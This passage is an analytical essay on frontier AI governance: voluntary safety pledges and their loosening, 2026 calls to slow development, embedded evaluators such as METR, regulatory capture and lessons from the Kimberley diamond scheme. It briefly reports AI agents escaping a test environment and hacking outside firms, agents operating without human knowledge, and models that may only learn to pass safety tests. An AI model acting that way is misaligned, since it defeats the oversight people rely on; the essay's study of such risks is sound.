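Other scorecards measure openness and safety more broadly. Stanford researchers score developers out of 100 for transparency, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The researchers had changed many of the questions, so the fall may partly reflect a harder test. In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, OpenAI got zero for explaining how it acquired its training data, because it had named only broad sources such as public information, partners and users.

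The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for stricter AI rules, surveyed companies for its safety index. OpenAI answered that American and British government institutes and three private groups had tested its o3 model before release. Anthropic received the highest grade in the July 2025 index, a C+. A panel of experts graded the companies against the panel's own idea of good practice as well as the companies' past promises.

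Companies have so far faced few consequences for breaking promises. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, about three weeks before publishing a first safety document on it. Google described the release as experimental. In an open letter that August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of violating the Seoul commitments. Google denied it, and the matter went no further because the commitments provide no way to settle such a dispute.

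### Companies that loosened their own rules

OpenAI revised its safety framework in April 2025. Under the new version, OpenAI may lower its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk has changed and publicly announce the adjustment, and it must keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. OpenAI also removed a model's ability to persuade people from the risks the framework tracks.

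Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026 by dropping its promise to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind, according to Time's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026). The promise had been in its Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, argued that stopping while competitors continued would not help anyone. Anthropic said it would instead publish regular risk reports and plans for improving safety, and match or exceed its competitors' efforts.

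A developer that stops alone loses customers and staff, and the public may be no safer if less careful developers overtake it. Both companies could cite this real problem, but it already existed when Anthropic made its promise. A company can comply with the Seoul commitments by revising its framework before it reaches a threshold, so the commitments are weakest when a company would lose the most by stopping. Nobody outside Anthropic had to approve the change.

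The companies disclosed these changes, and critics could compare the versions. That is some improvement on the Kimberley Process, where much of the evidence on compliance stayed confidential.

### The 2026 calls for a slower pace

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic said Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. That month, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued that the transparency laws and export controls Anthropic had favoured were no longer enough.

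On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. A week later AI workers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". On the first day it had 1,134 signatories, all from companies building frontier models (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). They included Amodei and staff of OpenAI, Google and Meta. By the next day it had more than 1,200 (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

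The signatories asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, but they did not ask for a slowdown itself. OpenAI backed the letter as a company. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's statement that "at some point in the future" progress might be so fast that the world would need to pace it. The letter set no threshold and gave nobody a duty, so no company could breach it. It did create a public record that senior people in competing companies thought a slowdown might be needed.

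In September Amodei called for an actual slowdown. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which could outrun people's ability to control it. And the OpenAI incident suggested to him that a more capable group of agents with similar faults could cause catastrophic damage. He proposed three steps:

- each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee;
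- developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress;
- democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei noted that the second would need government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Competition law generally forbids companies to agree to hold back their products. He also saw the evaluators as the way to verify any promise about pace, and compared them to the supervisors some regulators place inside banks.

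Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably to the essay. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed its call, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Karpf, a critic, asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down. Altman, Musk and Hassabis were giving up nothing by agreeing with the essay.

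On 30 November Amodei turned the plan into an outline for an American law with five elements:

- **Risk assessment.** Frontier developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
- **Testing and auditing.** Outsiders would test the models and check the companies' work.
- **Embedded evaluators.** The arrangement that Anthropic had adopted voluntarily would become compulsory.
- **Speed limits.** A company would wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
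- **Pacing.** The government could block training that it considered too risky.

The wait is meant to prevent a loop in which each model builds a better one before anyone has studied the last. Under the longest wait, a company that finished a model on 1 January could not use it to build a better one until the start of April. The outline would also move decisions away from the companies. Congress would set the rules, officials could stop a training run, and a company could not loosen a requirement by editing its own framework. Amodei still opposed a general pause, which he called "both infeasible and undesirable".

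Anthropic took some of these steps alone. It delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks for its next model. As an experiment, it also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. That is between a sixth and a quarter of the wait Amodei wants the law to impose on everyone. The difference is understandable, since a company that waits alone falls behind, but it also suggests that a developer will do much less voluntarily than it says it would accept as a common rule.

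The training delay probably has little practical effect. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic was meanwhile continuing its smaller-scale research, and other developers had made no matching promise.

The November plan had a worse reception than the September one. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the reception outside Anthropic as chilly. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. Two months earlier, he had welcomed the White House Accord and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. He therefore objected to making such duties compulsory, or at least to Anthropic's version of them.

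### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic began giving a team from METR employee-like access in October 2026. The company announced the arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and said METR would publish its risk assessments. Six METR employees received company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

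Besides testing a finished model, an evaluator inside the company can watch a model during training, follow the decisions about its release and question staff directly. In an earlier review of an Anthropic report on sabotage by AI systems, METR had to assume that many of the company's answers were given in good faith. It warned that its methods would not work against a developer trying to game the review. Access to internal systems should make such deception harder.

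Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, as Boero emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require METR to remove sensitive information. In METR's first assessments under a version of these terms, published on 5 November, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential information that could speed up other developers.

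METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to tell readers whether its findings depended on the missing material, which limits the harm from the redactions. It was also free to give its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore learn what METR concluded and roughly how much is missing, but have to trust its judgement on the details.

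Some of those conclusions were awkward for Anthropic. One was that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, which Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported alongside the calls to slow down. METR also examined part of the company's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

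The disagreement shows the limits of METR's authority. METR can tell the public that a company may have crossed a threshold, but Anthropic wrote the threshold and METR can't order it to do anything. By the definition used for the other regimes, the arrangement comes close to independent verification of Anthropic's conclusions, but it falls short because the company can still suppress evidence. METR's access also depends on Anthropic's continued consent, because no American law requires the company to grant it.

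These terms still seem better than those METR had earlier in the year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents inside several companies could start operating without human knowledge or permission. METR could disclose non-public information only with the companies' approval.

In mid-November, OpenAI announced its own arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). It reached agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study AI safety. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A short delay may be reasonable if a report describes a security hole that engineers need to fix. But a finding about a new model is much less useful if it appears only after the model has gone on sale.

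Evaluators may also face financial pressure. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, though companies have given it access to models and free use of them. Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm, to place evaluators inside Anthropic. Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). It said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. An investment that large gives Accenture a reason to keep Anthropic happy. Accenture also sells AI services to other businesses.

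Anthropic also admitted that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks the gap is deeper, because auditors normally check a company's claims against an accepted method of measurement, and there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. A model's good score on a safety test may only mean that training taught it to pass. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish more of the underlying evidence so that outside researchers can work out what the standards should be. Redactions like those in the November assessment make that harder, even when the evaluators who saw the evidence are honest and competent.

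## What a developer's endorsement says about an AI agreement

Critics who accuse AI developers of capturing regulation usually expect either rules so lax that developers will barely have to change anything, or strict rules that protect the largest developers from competition. These two charges need different evidence, because a company that wants to be left alone opposes expensive rules, while one that wants to keep rivals out may ask for them.

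### Rules that ask too little

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, is based on 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The researchers approached nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. Their main fear was that capture would lead to weak rules or none. In 15 of the interviews, they mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions policymakers consider. One concern was that companies' own safety policies, such as Anthropic's, would become the template for the law. The interviews are better evidence of how companies might influence policy than of how much influence they have.

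Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, describe one way safety research can delay regulation. Companies say their tests are rigorous enough to show when a model has become dangerous, but also say the science of testing is too young to write into law. In 2024, for example, Amodei called the immaturity of the science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". If policymakers accept both claims, voluntary policies can continue indefinitely. Yew and Judge compare the arrangement to credit-rating agencies, which earned fees from the banks whose bonds they rated.

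They do not argue that the tests are useless. Both of the companies' claims could be true, since a test may catch some dangers and still be too unreliable to serve as a legal threshold. The argument also applies less well to a company that later asks for binding rules, as Anthropic did in 2026.

Companies do not seem to exert much of this influence through public comments. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 proposed American rules and requests for information. In comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, so there was little sign that they were overwhelming regulators with technical material. But these comments are public, and Wei and colleagues note that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

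### Rules that shut out rivals

Only three of the 17 interviews mentioned companies using regulation against competitors. One expert thought developers had no reason to do so yet, because they had not turned their products into successful businesses. That reason has since weakened. According to Karpf, by September 2026 Anthropic had reported two profitable quarters in a row and was preparing to list its shares. Another expert said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when training a model costs billions of dollars. This is still a good argument about companies trying to train a frontier model from scratch, but it doesn't cover smaller firms with cheaper models.

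Lawmakers have tried to spare smaller firms by applying some laws only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, but startups dispute that this frees them from the burden, according to Lawfare. Large customers might, for instance, demand the same paperwork from every supplier. Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that because the frontier moves so fast, a threshold based on the characteristics of today's most advanced models will soon cover ordinary ones, including those of firms that can't afford to comply.

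Open-weight developers, which let anyone download and run their models, have a more specific complaint. A duty to monitor users would favour closed developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which run their models on their own servers and can watch for misuse. Open-weight developers often can't, and users can strip out their models' safeguards. But the duty might also reflect a real difference in risk. It would look more like protection for incumbents if it also covered open models too weak to do serious harm.

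*An open letter to Dario* (Gold, 2026) proposes testing Amodei's sincerity by asking him to support a law that would force companies to publish the weights of every model they offer to the public. Anthropic would lose a great deal under such a law, so its support would be hard to dismiss as self-interest. But a refusal would prove little, because a company that sincerely feared misuse would also object to giving everyone its most powerful models.

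In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) wants the government to regulate AI but not to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Others, such as Sacks, use the charge of capture to oppose regulation itself. Wei and colleagues question whether some of these accusations are sincere, since companies with a stake in the outcome also make them.

Both charges can apply to the same agreement. It could be strict for some firms and lax for those that endorsed it, for example by banning the release of powerful open-weight models while letting each closed developer judge its own safety.

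### Companies that want a rule for everyone

A developer may also endorse limits because it wants them but would lose too much by adopting them alone. A Fudan University analysis explains that Anthropic made this case in June 2026 for a verified pause across several countries. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company loses 10 by slowing down alone and 2 if every competitor does the same, and that it values the added safety at 1 in the first case and 5 in the second. It would be 9 worse off slowing down alone but 3 better off under a common rule.

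A sincere company might well loosen its own safety policy and campaign for a law in the same year, as Anthropic did. But an insincere company could do the same, and could make its support depend on conditions it expects nobody to meet, such as China joining a pause. Ferguson (2026) saw little sign in June of an AI arms control agreement between the United States and China.

A sincere company can help make the condition more likely to be met. The Institute for Progress recommends that the American government use its talks with China to prepare ways of verifying limits on AI research. Developers could offer their data centres for trial inspections, as chemical companies did with their plants before governments agreed on the Chemical Weapons Convention. The trials would take time and expose some confidential information, but inspectors would learn which methods work.

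Ball accepts that frontier developers need oversight but thinks a central government regulator would adapt too slowly. In his proposal, the government authorises several competing private bodies to certify developers. Certification is optional, and a certified developer gets protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. The government oversees the certifiers, and the plan includes safeguards against a race to the bottom.

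Developers may still choose the most lenient certifier, the problem Yew and Judge see in credit ratings. The size of the reward also limits how strict certifiers can be. A developer that expects to lose $50 million in lawsuits won't spend $200 million on certification to avoid them, unless the certificate has some other value. Ball's scheme could therefore be strict only where courts are likely to make developers pay for misuse, or where customers insist on a certificate.

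### How far AI resembles diamonds

The Kimberley Process had to cover thousands of traders and a great many diggers. Frontier AI should be easier to watch, at least at first, because few companies build it and training takes far more computing power than running the finished model. But a finished model is a file that a thief can copy exactly, so inspectors who had only a few sites to check during training might later have far too many. An AI agreement that checked models only at release would make much the same mistake as the Kimberley Process, which left controls at the mine optional.

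Outsiders know less about AI than they did about diamonds. Campaigners could visit Marange and talk to diggers, but they can't find out what an unreleased model does unless its developer gives them access. Experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues complained that companies withheld important information, and one pointed out that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about earlier models. Basel II may be a better comparison here than diamonds, because bank supervisors also relied on estimates that the banks understood better than they did.

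Governments have a stake in both the diamond and AI industries. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes a widespread belief among policymakers that dropping safety rules will make their countries secure by helping them dominate AI. The American government is also a customer. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* refers to reports that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency for offensive cyber operations. The Commerce Department meanwhile ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models. Zimbabwe's government wanted revenue from the Marange diamond fields, while the United States and China see AI as a source of military power, which they may be even less willing to limit.

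But governments would also suffer if terrorists used AI to make a weapon or if developers lost control of a model. Sierra Leone's government had a similar reason to keep rebels out of its diamond market. So governments may enforce limits on private misuse quite seriously but exempt their own agencies.

There is also less time to repair a weak agreement on AI. Members of the Kimberley Process have discussed a wider definition of conflict diamonds for over a decade without adopting one. Even the Montreal Protocol took three years to move from halving CFC production to ending it. AI development is speeding up, as METR found at Anthropic, and nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are public. Starting with a mild agreement and hoping members will strengthen it later is therefore riskier for AI than it was for diamonds.

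The speed of AI development also makes a detailed text risky. Dickinson argues that early laws about a particular technology lock in guesses about its future and entrench the largest firms, and would rather rely on general law, such as liability for harm. General law works poorly for catastrophes, since courts mostly act afterwards, but the warning about guesses is sound. Ball notes that many thresholds written before "reasoning" models appeared would not have covered those models, even though they were clearly at the frontier. Being able to change thresholds quickly is probably more important for an AI agreement than setting them perfectly at the start.

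### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries. Governments would agree on minimum standards, national regulators would apply them to developers, and the organisation would check whether each country was meeting them. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified ones. They could also stop exporting specialised chips to them. (Two of the twelve authors worked for Microsoft. Another was Lall, who wrote the critical study of Basel II.)

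In a stronger version, a country would have to write these bans into its own law to keep its certificate. Governments usually struggle to act together to punish one of their number, but under this rule the penalty would apply unless they acted together to stop it. The Kimberley diamond scheme already has a penalty of this kind, because members must refuse to trade with outsiders, but it has never had an independent body to decide which governments deserve to be members.

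One model for the proposal is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering. According to Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025), it assesses countries against 40 recommendations and 11 measures of whether enforcement works in practice, then follows up over the next three years. According to FATF's *High-Risk and Other Monitored Jurisdictions*, it publicly names countries with serious weaknesses, which puts pressure on them because they want to keep their place in the world economy. Kimberley reviews, by contrast, are confidential and have become less frequent.

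*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett, 2021) identifies two common failures. One is a certificate that doesn't reflect what its holder does in practice, and a body like this would help with that. The other is a programme that doesn't achieve its goals, which better inspections can't prevent if the standards are too low.

Trager and colleagues want a board that includes technical experts and civil society as well as countries with and without frontier developers. Campaigners would have more than the observer's seat they have in the Kimberley Process. But if withdrawing a certificate required consensus, one ally could protect a country, as Zimbabwe's neighbours protected Zimbabwe. If a majority could withdraw it, other members might still hesitate to cut off the United States because they would lose access to its models and chips, so the threat of withdrawal would work best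 against countries with little role in frontier AI.

Import bans would also be hard to apply. A car designed with uncertified AI looks like any other car, just as a polished diamond shows no sign of its origin. Chip controls are more practical because chips are physical goods and few companies can make the most advanced ones.

The proposal also leaves out AI built under a government's direct authority for military and other sensitive purposes, much as the Kimberley diamond scheme leaves out violence by armies. Trager and colleagues have a reasonable case for starting with civilian AI, because private companies build most frontier models and military agreements take longer. But companies also supply governments, so a model could fall outside the agreement once an army started to adapt it. By certifying countries, the proposal would probably avoid Kimberley's weak reviews. The voting rule would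 determine whether it also avoided Kimberley's vetoes, and the proposal's exemption for governments could become as damaging as Kimberley's.

### How much an endorsement should change a forecast

Suppose, using invented numbers throughout, that 100 proposed AI agreements are lax and 100 are strict. Developers endorse 80 of the lax proposals and 30 of the strict ones. The chance that an endorsed proposal is lax is then 80 out of 110, or 73 per cent.

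Now suppose that developers face a credible threat of harsher national laws. They have more reason to accept a strict agreement, so they endorse 60 per cent of the strict proposals instead of 30.

| | No credible threat | Credible threat |
|---|---|---|
| Lax proposals endorsed, out of 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Strict proposals endorsed, out of 100 | 30 | 60 |
| Chance that an endorsed proposal is lax | 73% | 57% |
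| Chance that an unendorsed proposal is lax | 22% | 33% |

With the threat, an endorsement raises the chance that a proposal is lax from 50 to only 57 per cent. A refusal to endorse also becomes weaker evidence that a proposal is strict. A forecaster therefore needs to know what developers expect to happen if the agreement fails.

A developer risks little by endorsing a strict rule that will never pass. Suppose there is no credible threat, but half of the 100 strict proposals have no chance of adoption, and developers endorse 80 per cent of those for the good publicity and 30 per cent of the rest. They then endorse 55 strict proposals in total, and the chance that an endorsed proposal is lax falls to 59 per cent, almost what it would be with a credible threat. But 40 of those 55 have no chance of adoption. If all the lax proposals could pass, then 80 of the 95 endorsed proposals that could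 be adopted are lax, or 84 per cent.

A company's response to a strict rule that might pass is a better guide to its intentions. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* notes that in 2024 the industry cooperated with the government on AI testing but fought California's safety bill. The institute considers the bill narrow because it covered only the largest companies and a small class of models, yet large parts of the industry opposed it. This suggests that companies rarely support strict rules that might pass, but one bill isn't enough to establish how often they do, and Anthropic was less hostile to it than its main competitors were.

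Several endorsements may provide little more evidence than one. If two developers decided independently at the rates in the first example, the chance that a proposal they both endorsed was lax would rise from 73 to 88 per cent, but it would stay at 73 per cent if the second followed the first. According to Gold, Altman agreed with Amodei's September 2026 essay within hours, so it would be unwise to treat their support as two independent judgements.

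The example measures only how lax a proposal is. Some of the strict proposals that developers endorse may be the ones that burden their rivals most, and a forecaster has to check for that separately.

### Why famous failures mislead

Most people who distrust industry-backed agreements have a few cases in mind, such as diamonds or cocoa, which they know about because the agreements failed in public. Few journalists cover schemes that work quietly or failed agreements that firms had always opposed.

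Suppose there are 100 industry-backed agreements and 100 others, and 40 in each group fail. Suppose also that a quarter of the industry-backed failures become famous, because a broken promise makes a good story, but only one in twenty of the other failures do. The public then hears of ten failures with industry support and two without, so industry support looks five times as dangerous even though both groups fail at the same rate.

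The same problem affects some research on AI. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) draws its evidence from news articles around large AI events. The researchers found 27 established patterns of corporate capture in these articles, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. The patterns are useful for recognising the methods companies use. But journalists chose what to report, so the articles can't show how often those methods succeed or fail.

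Looking only at agreements that exist can also make firms seem less powerful than they are. If firms stop a strict agreement before governments sign it, they get what they wanted, but nobody counts the agreement as a failed regime.

Evidence from larger samples is more mixed. Tran and colleagues' review of research on American federal rules reports that early studies found little sign of disproportionate business influence, while later studies with more data did find it. In one study of 854 rules, about two thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Darnall and colleagues compared 189 ecolabels and found weaker rules where industry associations were in charge. None of this evidence comes from international agreements, but the researchers did not choose cases because those cases had failed.

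### What to read besides the list of supporters

A draft's text can easily be stronger evidence than its list of supporters. In the first example, suppose that 60 per cent of strict proposals and 10 per cent of lax ones provide for independent inspectors, regardless of who endorses them. Of the 110 endorsed proposals, 18 strict ones and 8 lax ones would then include this provision. Finding it in an endorsed draft would lower the chance that the draft is lax from 73 to 31 per cent.

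An agreement's definitions deserve as much attention as its duties. Europe's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, but how far this duty extends depends on how lawyers read one definition, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. OpenAI did not report an incident involving RubyGems in May 2026, and the institute thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. A forecaster reading an international draft should check whether its definitions cover models companies use only internally and models they adapt for armies.

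The next step is to compare each duty with what the endorsing companies already do. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues suggested that large companies may want the law to copy their existing practices, so that only their competitors have to spend more. The exemptions and thresholds show which competitors would be affected.

Strict drafts help show what milder ones lack. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research. Verification is central to the draft because the two governments do not trust each other. Few developers would endorse such a text, and it may be stricter than governments could accept. But if a milder draft promises limits and leaves verification to a later meeting, the limits will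 probably be weak at least until verification is settled.

Some obligations can't take effect until someone has built the institutions they depend on. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined what it would take to make OpenAI's 2026 plan for governing frontier AI work, and found that the plan's obligations have to be met in order and depend on prerequisites it doesn't state. A promise of outside testing, for instance, means little until there are qualified testers and an agreed way to report the results. The chocolate companies' promise of certification had the same weakness. A forecaster should therefore look for a budget, a named body and a penalty that applies automatically if the deadline is missed.

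The voting rules show whether an agreement can survive a dispute. They determine who can block a penalty, who can tighten a threshold, and whether a company or government can loosen its own obligations without anyone else's consent.

If earlier drafts are public, they can show which demands the negotiators gave up. Anyone who compared the 2001 and 2002 versions of the Kimberley diamond rules could have seen that negotiators had weakened the requirement for independent audits before any diamonds were shipped under a Kimberley certificate.
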